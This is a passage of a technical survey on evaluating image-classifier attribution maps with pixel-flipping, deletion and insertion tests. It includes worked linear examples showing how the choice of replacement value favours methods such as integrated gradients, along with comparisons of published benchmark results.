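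Flipping a pixel removes its evidence and adds evidence for the opposite conclusion. When Bach and colleagues flipped high-scored background pixels around a 3, the digit became an 8. The map had correctly marked the blank space that distinguishes the two digits, but the curve combines the effect of losing that evidence with the effect of adding evidence for an 8. Flipping also requires almost every pixel to be black or white. For photographs, Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

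Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to photographs. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the patches with random colours, starting with the highest-scored. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), for which higher is better:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big(f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big) \right\rangle$$

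Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ patches have been replaced, $L$ is the total number of patches replaced, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. They stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the most relevant regions. They repeated each test ten times to even out the random colours. With 5,040 images, this took about five million classifier runs for each method on each dataset.

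An AOPC value means little by itself, so Samek and colleagues compared every method with a random ranking of the patches. LRP did best on all three photograph collections, and saliency did worst. Saliency did worse than the random ranking on SUN397 but at first did better than it on MIT Places, although the same classifier handled both. The researchers suggest that the SUN397 photographs differed too much from the classifier's training images for its gradients to be reliable.

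### Deletion and insertion

According to Picard and colleagues, the two most popular tests today are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). Deletion sets pixels to zero in batches, highest-scored first, until the whole image is zero. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the same order until the photograph is complete. Both tests record the probability of the predicted class at each step, so the area under each curve lies between 0 and 1.

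RISE is an attribution method that scores pixels by running the classifier on randomly masked copies of the image. On ResNet-50, it had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Grad-CAM, which derives a coarse map from a late layer of the network, had 0.123 and 0.677.

Petsiuk and colleagues give practical reasons for using different replacement values for insertion and deletion. If the tester restores an oval region of pixels on a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. A blurred canvas has no such sharp edges, and it raised the insertion scores of all methods. Blurring works poorly for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They write that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Much of the later criticism of the test concerns the difference between this aim and removing information.

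### When the two tests use the same images

Insertion restores the highest-scored pixels first, so its reverse is a test that removes the lowest-scored pixels first. If these two tests use the same replacement value, they produce the same images in opposite order, and the areas under their curves are equal. Deletion run backwards is a different test from insertion because it restores the lowest-scored pixels first.

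Møller and colleagues state that the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area. In their formula, deletion removes the lowest-scored pixels first and plots 1 minus the output, so the identity does not cover the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-scored pixels first.

The saturating function from the earlier sections shows the difference. Take an image of three pixels, all equal to 1, and let the output be $f(x_1 + x_2)$, which levels off once the sum reaches 1. The third pixel has no effect. Zero is the replacement value in every test:

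| Ranking, highest first | Deletion, highest first | Insertion, highest first | Removal, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 (area 0.50) | 0, 1, 1, 1 (area 0.83) | 1, 1, 1, 0 (area 0.83) |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 (area 0.83) | 0, 1, 1, 1 (area 0.83) | 1, 1, 1, 0 (area 0.83) |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 (area 0.83) | 0, 0, 1, 1 (area 0.50) | 1, 1, 0, 0 (area 0.50) |

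The last two columns always have the same area. Deletion gives the first ranking a better score than the second, because the output falls only when both useful pixels are gone. Insertion gives these two rankings the same score, because one useful pixel is enough to restore the output. It gives a worse score to the third ranking, which deletion scores the same as the second.

For a linear classifier, all three tests agree. Replacing a given pixel always changes the logit by the same amount, so at each step the deletion and insertion logits add up to the logit of the photograph plus the logit of the fully replaced image. A better deletion area therefore always means a better insertion area. When the evidence is redundant, this no longer holds, as in the table.

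Deletion tests usually replace pixels with zero, while insertion tests usually start from a blurred image. This difference breaks both relations, even for a linear classifier. Deletion with zero depends on each pixel's weight times its value, whereas insertion from a blur depends on the weight times the difference between the pixel and its blurred copy. A pixel in a smooth white wall may therefore have a large effect on the deletion score and almost none on the insertion score. If a map scores well on deletion and poorly on insertion, the cause may be the change of replacement value, redundancy in the classifier, or both.

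A map's sharpness also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied how finely its own method divides the image, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and reports that sharper maps scored better on deletion and more spread-out maps scored better on insertion.

### Other settings

Attribution maps mostly explain a logit, but deletion and insertion tests usually measure a probability. Suppose the logit of class A is $5x_1 + 3x_2$, that of class B is $5x_1 + 1$, and both pixels are 1. The logits are then 8 and 6, and class A has a probability of 0.88. Deleting $x_1$ lowers the logit of A by 5 but leaves its probability at 0.88, because the logit of B falls by the same amount. Deleting $x_2$ lowers the logit of A by only 3, but its probability drops to 0.27 and the classifier switches to B. A map that ranks $x_1$ first therefore scores better than one that ranks $x_2$ first if the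 test measures the logit, but worse if it measures the probability.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, construct a counterexample of this kind for tests that track accuracy, the share of altered images the classifier still gets right. They recommend tracking the classifier's score for the explained class instead.

Replacing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 classifier runs. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, note that some researchers set the batch size, the number of pixels replaced at each step, to the image's height, which would cut this to 224 runs. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) uses only ten steps. Large batches leave fewer points on the curve, which may make two maps hard to tell apart.

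A tester can also estimate the area under the full curve by averaging the output at randomly chosen points. Møller and colleagues show that this estimate is correct on average and bound its error. For a curve between 0 and 1, their bound implies that an estimate from 200 random points differs from the true area by more than 0.1 at most 4% of the time.

Many combinations of these settings are common in the literature, and without a true map nobody can tell which is right. Wickstrøm and colleagues show that a researcher can search the accepted settings for one that favours a particular method. On MNIST, changing only the replacement value, from uniform noise to a blur, moved LRP from last to first among three methods.

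### Lost information or a strange image

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted perturbation tests partly because altered photographs are out-of-distribution. If a classifier wasn't trained on images of dogs covered in black dots, its output may fall because of the dots, even if they hide nothing important.

Wang and Wang tested this by comparing Grad-CAM with random masking on ImageNet photographs. At first, removing random pixels lowered the output of VGG-16 faster than removing the pixels Grad-CAM scored highest. Taken at face value, this would mean random scores explain the classifier better than Grad-CAM does. The advantage shrank as they removed more pixels.

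The spatial pattern of the removed pixels may affect a method's score. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a solid block, while random pixels are scattered over the image. Saliency and two related methods based on the backward pass also have scattered top pixels, and all three did better than the methods whose top pixels form blocks.

To separate the effect of the masking pattern from that of location, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest and removed them in random order. The output fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking. Shuffling therefore improved the result even though it discarded Grad-CAM's ranking of those pixels. The difference between the shuffled and original orders was largest when about half of the selected pixels were gone, and it vanished at the end, when both orders had removed the same pixels.

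The experiment shows convincingly that scattering the removed pixels affects the score, but not that strangeness is the only reason. Scattered dots also destroy fine texture across the whole object, while a solid block leaves the texture outside it intact. Some of the faster fall may therefore reflect the loss of information the classifier used. Wang and Wang concede that they could not change the pattern, location and number of removed pixels independently.

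Samek and colleagues treated the random ranking's curve as a floor, which is reasonable when every method removes patches of the same size. When the test removes single pixels, a random ranking benefits from scattering the removed pixels, so a smooth map can score worse than a random one while still marking the right region. A fairer control for a smooth map would be an equally smooth random map.

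Integrated gradients may benefit from scatter as well. In the pixel-flipping experiment of *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall in the classifier's score, after which the curve levelled off. One photograph of a dog lost most of its score after 10% of the pixels were changed, although it looked almost intact. The review treats this as an adversarial example, an image with small changes that mislead a classifier, and reports that LRP did not produce such cases. The problem occurred even though the test filled removed pixels by inpainting, which estimates them from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts.

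Researchers disagree about whether unnatural images distort the deletion test or the insertion test more. *Making Sense of Dependence* favors deletion because it starts from the real photograph, while insertion from a black image starts far from anything the classifier was trained on. Picard and colleagues support this by measuring how far each altered image was from ordinary images in the classifier's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not out-of-distribution. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, argue that deletion produced adversarial inputs in their tests on video classifiers.

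Both sides can be right. Once deletion has driven the probability close to zero, later steps add almost nothing to the area, so most of it has to come from the early images, which still resemble the photograph. But the dog example shows that a small, scattered change can be enough to mislead a classifier, so the area can still depend on how quickly deleting the map's top pixels misleads the classifier.

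### Removing the lowest scores first

A perturbation test can start with the most relevant pixels (most relevant first, or MoRF) or the least relevant (LeRF). In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) start with the lowest-scored pixels and record how much the output changes, so a flatter curve is better. They cite Srinivas and Fleuret, who found that removing the highest-scored pixels first is more likely to create artefacts, and that random scores then do about as well as many attribution methods.

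The argument for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first is that artefacts then count against a map. In the usual deletion test, a map scores better if removing its top pixels happens to confuse the classifier. When the lowest-ranked pixels go first, a map scores well only if the output changes little, and a strange image is unlikely to keep the output stable. The random ranking also becomes a more useful control, because it soon removes pixels that the classifier needs.

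The reversed test instead checks whether the pixels with low scores are unimportant, as Khakzar and colleagues say. In the three-pixel example, it could not distinguish a map that ranked both useful pixels at the top from one that ranked a useful pixel last.

Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first helps avoid out-of-distribution images only in the first part of the curve. If the tester continues until every pixel is gone, the test uses the same images as insertion with the same replacement value, and most of the insertion score that Picard and colleagues measured came from out-of-distribution images. Stopping early avoids those images but leaves the order of the remaining pixels untested.

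The symmetric relevance gain combines the two removal orders by subtracting the area under the highest-first curve from the area under the lowest-first curve. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* uses this measure. The subtraction cancels any artefact that lowers both curves equally, but not artefacts that affect one end of the ranking more than the other. A random ranking scores zero on average, since reversing it gives another random ranking, so the measure needs no separate random control.

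### Order and size of the scores

All of these tests use the scores only to rank the pixels. A map with scores of 100, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with scores of 3, 2 and 1, although the first attributes nearly everything to a single pixel. Cubing every score would break a map's completeness without changing its deletion or insertion area. Taking absolute values does change the result, because it reorders the pixels.

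Other tests do use the size of the scores, so they can measure whether a method gets the amounts right, which a test based on an area cannot. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe versions that add up the scores in each batch and correlate the sums with the classifier's outputs. Ancona and colleagues similarly checked whether the scores in a random group of pixels added up to the effect of deleting that group.

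The right order of pixels depends on what the scores mean. A map does well on a deletion test if it ranks pixels by contribution, but saliency ranks them by sensitivity, and the two orders can be opposite, as in the example of the two investments. A saliency map can therefore score poorly even when all its values are correct, so Wang and Wang argue that deletion tests should not be used to evaluate saliency.

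## Why a test favours methods that share its replacement value

A deletion test favours maps that rank pixels by how far the class score falls when those pixels are replaced. That fall depends on the replacement value, and many attribution methods already assume such a value because they measure each pixel against a reference image. For a linear classifier, one can prove that no ranking beats the one from integrated gradients when its reference image equals the replacement value. Deep networks are not linear, so for them this result is only a prediction to check against experiments.

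### The linear case

Let the logit be $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for a greyscale image of $d$ pixels, and let $r$ be the image that supplies the replacement values. It can be a single colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. Removing pixel $i$ changes its value from $x_i$ to $r_i$, which lowers the logit by

$$c_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

This holds at every stage of the test, because in a weighted sum the effect of one pixel does not depend on the others. If the test removes the pixels in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the logit after $k$ removals is

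$$f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{u_j}$$

Now add up the logits after all $d$ steps. The first pixel to go lowers all $d$ of them, the next lowers $d - 1$, and the last lowers only one. The summed deletion score, for which lower is better, is therefore

$$D = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\,c_{u_j}$$

The first term is the same for every ranking. The score $D$ is lowest when the largest contributions are paired with the largest multipliers, so the best ranking puts the pixels in descending order of $c_i$. If two pixels adjacent in the ranking are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers $D$ by the difference between their contributions, and repeated swaps lead to the descending order.

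The gradient of a linear classifier is $w$ everywhere, so integrated gradients with reference $r$ gives pixel $i$ a score of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is its contribution $c_i$. Ranking pixels by these scores gives the lowest possible logit after every step, as well as the lowest total, so integrated gradients with this reference still wins if the test stops early. The same holds for a colour image if each pixel's score is the signed sum of its three colour scores.

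The proof also covers other methods. On a linear classifier, gradient times input and the basic LRP rule both give pixel $i$ a score of $w_i x_i$, so they score best on the test when its replacement value is zero. DeepLIFT scores best when the replacement value equals its reference. Picard and colleagues add two methods that themselves remove pixels. Occlusion replaces one pixel at a time and records how far the logit falls, so it also returns $w_i x_i$ when it replaces pixels with zero. RISE, which masks pixels at random, returns half of $w_i x_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every pixel, so it produces the same ranking.

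Saliency and SmoothGrad both return $w_i$, which does not depend on the pixel's value. Their ranking would be best for a test that darkened every removed pixel by the same amount, but no common test does this.

A test can also fill removed pixels with random values. If it uses uniform noise between black (0) and white (1), the average contribution of a pixel is $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, and a mid-grey reference gives the best ranking on average. This partly answers a question about noise references and noise tests that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* left open. On a linear classifier, averaging over many noise references ranks pixels best, but only because it gives the same scores as mid-grey. A single noise image usually does worse than mid-grey. Goh and colleagues nevertheless saw an improvement when they replaced an all-zero reference with a single noise image and tested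 with random colours. The linear argument can explain this improvement if their all-zero reference was far from the average colour, but not if it was grey.

### Four pixels, three replacement values

Take an image of four pixels with values $x = (0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.5,\ 0.1)$, weights $w = (4,\ 2,\ -1,\ -3)$ and no bias. The logit is $0.8 + 1.8 - 0.5 - 0.3 = 1.8$. The contributions depend on the replacement value:

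| Replacement | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| White (1) | −3.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Pixel 1 is dark and has a large positive weight. Replacing it with black lowers the logit by 0.8, while replacing it with white raises the logit by 3.2. Changing the replacement value from black to white therefore moves the pixel from second place to last in the ranking.

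With black replacement, the order 2, 1, 4, 3 gives logits of 0, −0.8, −0.5 and 0, which add up to −1.3. The white-reference order gives 2.1, 2.6, 0.8 and 0, a total of 5.5. The same calculation for the other cases gives these summed deletion scores:

| Ranking | Black replacement | Mid-grey replacement | White replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | −1.3 | 5.2 | 11.7 |
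| Integrated gradients, mid-grey reference | 3.2 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, white reference | 5.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Signed saliency | −0.1 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Average over all orders | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.7 |

The black and white references each score best on the test that uses their own colour and worse than a random order on the other. Saliency comes second with black replacement and last with white. Its order, 1, 2, 3, 4, is the reverse of the best order for white, so its score of 16.9 is the worst possible on that test. White replacement brightens every pixel, which raises the logit wherever the pixel's weight is positive.

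The classifier and the maps are the same in both columns. Saliency clearly beats integrated gradients with a white reference in the black test, but the order reverses in the white test. The conclusion of a paper that used only one of these tests would therefore depend on which one it used.

The guarantee holds only for signed scores. If the tester ranks the white-reference map by absolute value, the order becomes 1, 4, 3, 2 and the score on the white test rises from −1.5 to 11.1, which is worse than random. Pixel 1 has the largest absolute score, but whitening it raises the logit. Many published comparisons take absolute values before ranking, so a matching reference may help much less on those tests.

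### Noise that brightens every pixel

Picard and colleagues use the linear classifier to argue that different replacement values make different methods optimal. Their result for zero replacement is correct, although they drop a minus sign in the derivation. Their formula for integrated gradients also has an extra factor of ½, because they differentiate with respect to the photograph instead of the image on the path, which puts an extra $\alpha$ in the integral. The scores would then add up to only half of the change in the logit, but halving every score does not change their ranking.

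A second proposition contains a more serious mistake. It concerns a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, and it claims that saliency and SmoothGrad then minimise the deletion score. The noise has a mean of 0.5, so on average it brightens the pixel and changes the logit by $+0.5\,w_i$. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = d\,f(x) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\,w_{u_j}$$

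The sum now has a plus sign, so removing the pixels with the smallest weights first gives the lowest score. Saliency removes those with the largest weights first, which gives the highest possible score. For the four pixels above, saliency's order scores 15.7 and the reverse order scores 3.7. The proof in the paper reuses the descending order from the zero case, where removing pixel $i$ lowers the logit by $w_i x_i$.

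The proposition is still right that changing the replacement scheme can change which kind of method is best, which is the point Picard and colleagues wanted to make. The best order depends only on the weights under added noise, but on the weights times the pixel values under zero replacement.

Saliency does come out best in a modified version of the test. Suppose the noise has a mean of zero. The expected logit then never changes, every ranking has the same expected deletion score, and the test cannot separate the methods. But the tester could record the squared change in the logit instead. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, its expected value after $k$ steps is

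$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{u_j}^2$$

This grows fastest when the pixels with the largest absolute weights are replaced first, so absolute saliency gives the best ranking. In the example, that order is 1, 4, 2, 3, and the squared changes add up to $100\,\sigma^2$, against $87\,\sigma^2$ for signed saliency. Saliency does best here because the test measures sensitivity to small unbiased changes.

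The noise schemes in the paper's experiments also differ from the operation in the proposition. They *fill* removed pixels with uniform or Gaussian noise, which erases the old values, so the best order again depends on the pixel values. For uniform noise, the best order is the mid-grey order.

### Where the proof stops

In a deep network, the effect of removing a pixel depends on which pixels the test has already removed. A small network shows how this breaks the proof. Let the logit be

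$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.4\,x_3$$

and let the image be $(1,\ 0.6,\ 1)$, so that the logit is $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$. The test replaces pixels with black.

| Reference for integrated gradients | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Order | Summed deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.4 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.6 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.4 |

The grey reference scores better than the black one here, even though the test replaces pixels with black. The ReLU contributes its 0.6 only when pixels 1 and 2 are both intact, so blackening pixel 1 alone removes the whole 0.6. Integrated gradients with a black reference dims both pixels at once and divides the 0.6 between them, so pixel 3 ranks first.

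Møller and colleagues state a condition under which one ranking can be best throughout a test. For each number $n$, find the set of $n$ pixels that best preserves the output when the test masks all the others. If each set contains the set for $n - 1$, a single ranking produces all of them, and the ranking with the best area is also the best at every $n$. A linear classifier always meets this condition, but the small network does not. With one pixel visible on a black background, the best choice is pixel 3, which gives a logit of 0.4. With two visible, it is pixels 1 and 2, which give 0.6. A ranking that starts with pixel 3 cannot have pixels 1 and 2 as its first two, so the ranking with the best area cannot be the best at every $n$.

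Softmax adds another complication, because each class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. A ReLU network is linear only within a small region, and turning a single bright pixel black moves the input out of that region.

Two parts of the argument still apply to any network when the reference equals the replacement value. The first is completeness, which means that the integrated gradients scores add up to exactly the drop in the logit from the start to the end of the deletion curve. The second is that the method and the test share both end points. Between them, integrated gradients uses evenly dimmed photographs, while the test uses photographs that are partly intact and partly black.

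A matched method also automatically agrees with the test about pixels that already have the replacement colour, because it scores them zero and removing them changes nothing. How much this helps the method depends on how many such pixels the images contain.

### How rankings change with the replacement value

Picard and colleagues (published December 2025, manuscript dated June 2024) tested how much the replacement value matters for trained classifiers. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with 11 replacement schemes. Some schemes replaced pixels with a constant, such as zero, the dataset's mean colour or the median colour. Others used random colours, uniform or Gaussian noise, or the photograph's own pixels in a shuffled order. Two scrambled the photograph's frequency components.

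Deletion rankings of the methods changed considerably from one scheme to the next. The same instability appeared on a vision transformer (ViT), with 9 schemes and 6,000 maps. Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer.

Insertion rankings change little with the replacement value, which is surprising at first because on a linear classifier insertion depends on that value exactly as deletion does. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the starting image, which is made entirely of replacement values and so lies far outside the training distribution. The methods that score best are those that restore a normal-looking photograph in the fewest steps, and these may be much the same whether the starting image is grey or full of noise. Their finding that about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images fits this account.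 If it is right, the insertion rankings agree because they share a distortion, so their agreement is a poor reason to trust them.

The deletion result shows that the replacement value matters, but it is weaker evidence that the cause is a match between that value and the method's reference. The schemes also differ in how strongly they disturb an image. Picard and colleagues found that existing schemes which remove more information also push images further from the training distribution. A method whose top pixels are scattered over the image may score better under a scheme that creates conspicuous dots than under a gentler one, for reasons unrelated to any reference. Picard and colleagues also generated every map with a software library's default settings, so the references stayed fixed while the replacements varied. An experiment has to vary both to isolate the effect of matching.

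### Matches in published experiments

An early test of integrated gradients deliberately used black both as the method's reference and as the replacement for removed pixels. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) compared integrated gradients with saliency on 150 ImageNet photographs, using the GoogLeNet classifier. They removed the 5,000 highest-scored pixels, 10% of each image, in steps of 100. The class score fell more when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients.

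According to a footnote, blacking out is "a natural mechanism for removing the information carried by the pixel", and more natural than the random colours of Samek and colleagues, especially since black is also the natural reference for images. This position is consistent, but saliency has no reference to match the replacement value, so only one of the two competing methods could benefit. The experiment also differs from the linear proof because the explanations were for probabilities and summed absolute values over the colour channels. The size of any advantage is therefore unknown.

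Sundararajan and colleagues had other evidence that does not depend on the match. They measured what share of each map's total score fell inside human-drawn boxes around the object. Integrated gradients had the larger share on 82 of 100 photographs, with an average difference of 8.4 percentage points. In one photograph of a reflex camera, saliency highlighted areas above and to the left of the camera. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the classifier's score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997. This is good evidence that the classifier did not need those areas, although strictly it shows only that black worked as well there. Both results suggest that integrated gradients would probably have beaten saliency on these photographs without a matching test, though by a different margin.

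The clearest sign of a match comes from handwritten digits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, introduced FullGrad, which combines gradient times input with maps of how much the biases in each layer contribute to the output. Their test removes the lowest-scored pixels first by turning them black and records the relative change in the output, so a good map has a low value. On MNIST, the results were as follows:

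| Share of pixels removed | Random order | Saliency | FullGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Integrated gradients did best on MNIST at every level of pixel removal, but FullGrad did best on ImageNet photographs, where the test also blacked out pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that MNIST suits integrated gradients because its pixels are either black or white and the test replaces removed pixels with black.

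The score of exactly zero supports their suggestion. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and integrated gradients with a black reference gives all of it a score of zero. Removing pixels in increasing order of absolute score therefore removes the background first. Replacing black pixels with black leaves the image, and so the output, unchanged. The value stays near zero at 70% and jumps at 90%, as one would expect if the background runs out and the test starts erasing the digit's strokes.

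A map that ranked pixels by brightness alone, ignoring the classifier, would also score zero at the 50% level. The first row of the table is therefore almost no evidence that integrated gradients explains this network well. The last row is better evidence, because the score there depends on how the map ranks the strokes. Photographs have few perfectly black pixels, so this shortcut mostly doesn't work on ImageNet, where integrated gradients did not perform best.

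*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* comes closer to the experiment that varies both values, because it puts every reference through both a mean-colour test and a blurring test. The blurred reference used the same blur width as the blurring test, and it caught up with the leading references only on that test, as the linear proof predicts.

The best-performing references were drawn from uniform noise and from the training images. They may have benefited from a less obvious match on the mean-replacement test. On a linear classifier, training-image references act like their average, which is close to the value the test gives removed pixels. But both kinds of reference also did well on the blurring test, where neither matches the replacement pixels, so matching cannot fully explain their results. In another test, which removed a single box around each map's centre of mass,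 all the references performed about equally and only slightly better than random noise.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) provides another comparison, for a method called SAMP. SAMP builds its path greedily, at each step changing the pixels that affect the output most. It follows one path from the photograph to a reference and another from a reference to the photograph, and adds up the scores. With the first reference fixed at black, the choice of the second changed the results on ImageNet as follows:

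| Second reference | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.254 | 0.779 |
| White | 0.272 | 0.743 |
| Uniform noise | 0.257 | 0.681 |
| "G" | 0.218 | 1.130 |

The insertion values can exceed 1 because the test divides each logit by the logit of the full photograph. The main text describes "G" as Gaussian noise, but the appendix describes it as the blurred image from which the insertion test starts and attributes the good result to this match. If the appendix is right, using a matching reference instead of a black one raised the insertion score by almost half, the largest effect of matching in any of these experiments.

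SAMP also did better on each test when its path ran in the same direction as the test. Using only the path that removes pixels gave a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.659, while using only the path that restores them gave 0.199 and 1.330. This supports the idea that in a deep network a shared end point is only part of a match, and that a method gains more when it also evaluates images like those in the test.

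However, a method doesn't need a matching reference to score well. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) still describe a black reference as standard practice, and they use one for every path method they compare except those that define their own path. Their method and an earlier one, IDGI, divide the change in output at each step of the path among the pixels according to the squared gradients. Neither multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the reference, so neither automatically gives black pixels a score of zero. On a linear classifier, both would rank pixels by the size of their weights if the photograph had a higher logit than the reference. Yet both had better deletion scores than integrated gradients on all six ImageNet classifiers they tested. On ResNet101, for example, they scored 0.327 and 0.321, against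 0.388 for integrated gradients.

### Bias, or two answers to one question?

One can argue that matching the replacement value to the reference is not a bias. A test that blackens pixels measures how much the logit falls when those pixels turn black. Integrated gradients with a black reference tries to estimate that fall, whereas a white reference gives an estimate for white pixels. Marking the white-reference map down for failing a black test would penalise it for not describing a change it was never meant to describe. In the four-pixel example, both maps are exactly right about the change they do describe. On this view, a tester *should* match the replacement to the reference, as Sundararajan and colleagues did in 2016, and the test then checks how well the method computed its estimate. The check is somewhat informative for a deep network, because a matched method can still score worse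 than others there.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* partly supports this view. It treats every reference as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent, and no experiment can show which of these assumptions is true. The article therefore says that a fuller comparison would test every reference under every corresponding form of removal.

The argument for calling this a bias is that people usually present deletion scores as showing which method is more faithful to the classifier, without adding "when black represents missing pixels". If using white instead would reverse the ranking, the scores don't support the general claim, however well each method measures what it was designed to measure.

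A matched test also cannot detect an error that it shares with the method, such as the missing credit for a black ball. The test and the method agree because they make the same assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. If matching only made the test fit what the method measures, it should not help a map that ignores the classifier, yet on MNIST it would help a brightness map.

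There is a convincing case for matching the reference to the replacement value when a map is only meant to predict what happens if someone blackens parts of the image. That case does not justify using a deletion test to choose the reference. For a linear classifier, the reference with the best deletion score is the one that matches the replacement value, so a researcher who chooses a reference by its score learns only which colour the tester used. In comparisons between integrated gradients and methods such as saliency, an unknown part of the difference may also come from this match.

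Two additions would make such comparisons easier to interpret. The first is to test each reference with several replacement values, as proposed in the 2020 Distill article, and check whether a method still leads when its reference differs from the replacement value. The second is a control map that ranks pixels only by their distance from the replacement value. Unlike a random order, this control can reveal the shortcut available on MNIST. In the four-pixel example it scores 0.2 on the black test, well ahead of the random average of 2.7, although it does not use the weights.

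Scores from tests with different replacement values should not go into one ranking. In the example, the random average is 2.7 with black and 7.7 with white, so a score of 5 would be worse than random on the black test and better than random on the white one.

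## How the methods rank under a fixed replacement value

In 2026 Møller and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the fourth classifier is a vision transformer (ViT). ConvNeXt is newer than the other two convolutional networks and includes ideas from transformers. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. For every method, deletion sets the removed pixels to zero and insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph.

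### Nine methods on four classifiers

Saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP use gradients at the pixels. Grad-SHAP is a quick variant of expected gradients that averages over a few random points. Grad-CAM and its refinement, Grad-CAM++, take a coarse map from a late layer. RISE masks random parts of the image. Smooth Pixel Mask searches for one smooth region, here 10% of the image, that preserves the output. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) adds noise to find how much of the image the classifier can do without.

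The remaining two methods, NEMt and Ra-NEM, train a second network to produce the map. NEMt trains it to find a small set of pixels that is enough for the prediction. Ra-NEM, which Møller and colleagues introduce, trains it to optimise the insertion and deletion areas directly.

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 | 0.294 |
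| Grad-SHAP | 0.389 | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.362 | 0.343 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.436 | 0.474 | 0.251 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.304 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.311 | – | 0.455 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 | 0.494 |

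IBA and RISE are practically tied on the three convolutional networks, where RISE averages 0.451. IBA appears well ahead in the overall averages because its average leaves out the transformer.

Integrated gradients beats saliency on all four classifiers. Its lead is large on ConvNeXt and the transformer, but only 0.017 on VGG16 and 0.001 on ResNet50. It should have some advantage, because a deletion test rewards ranking pixels by their contribution, while saliency ranks them by sensitivity.

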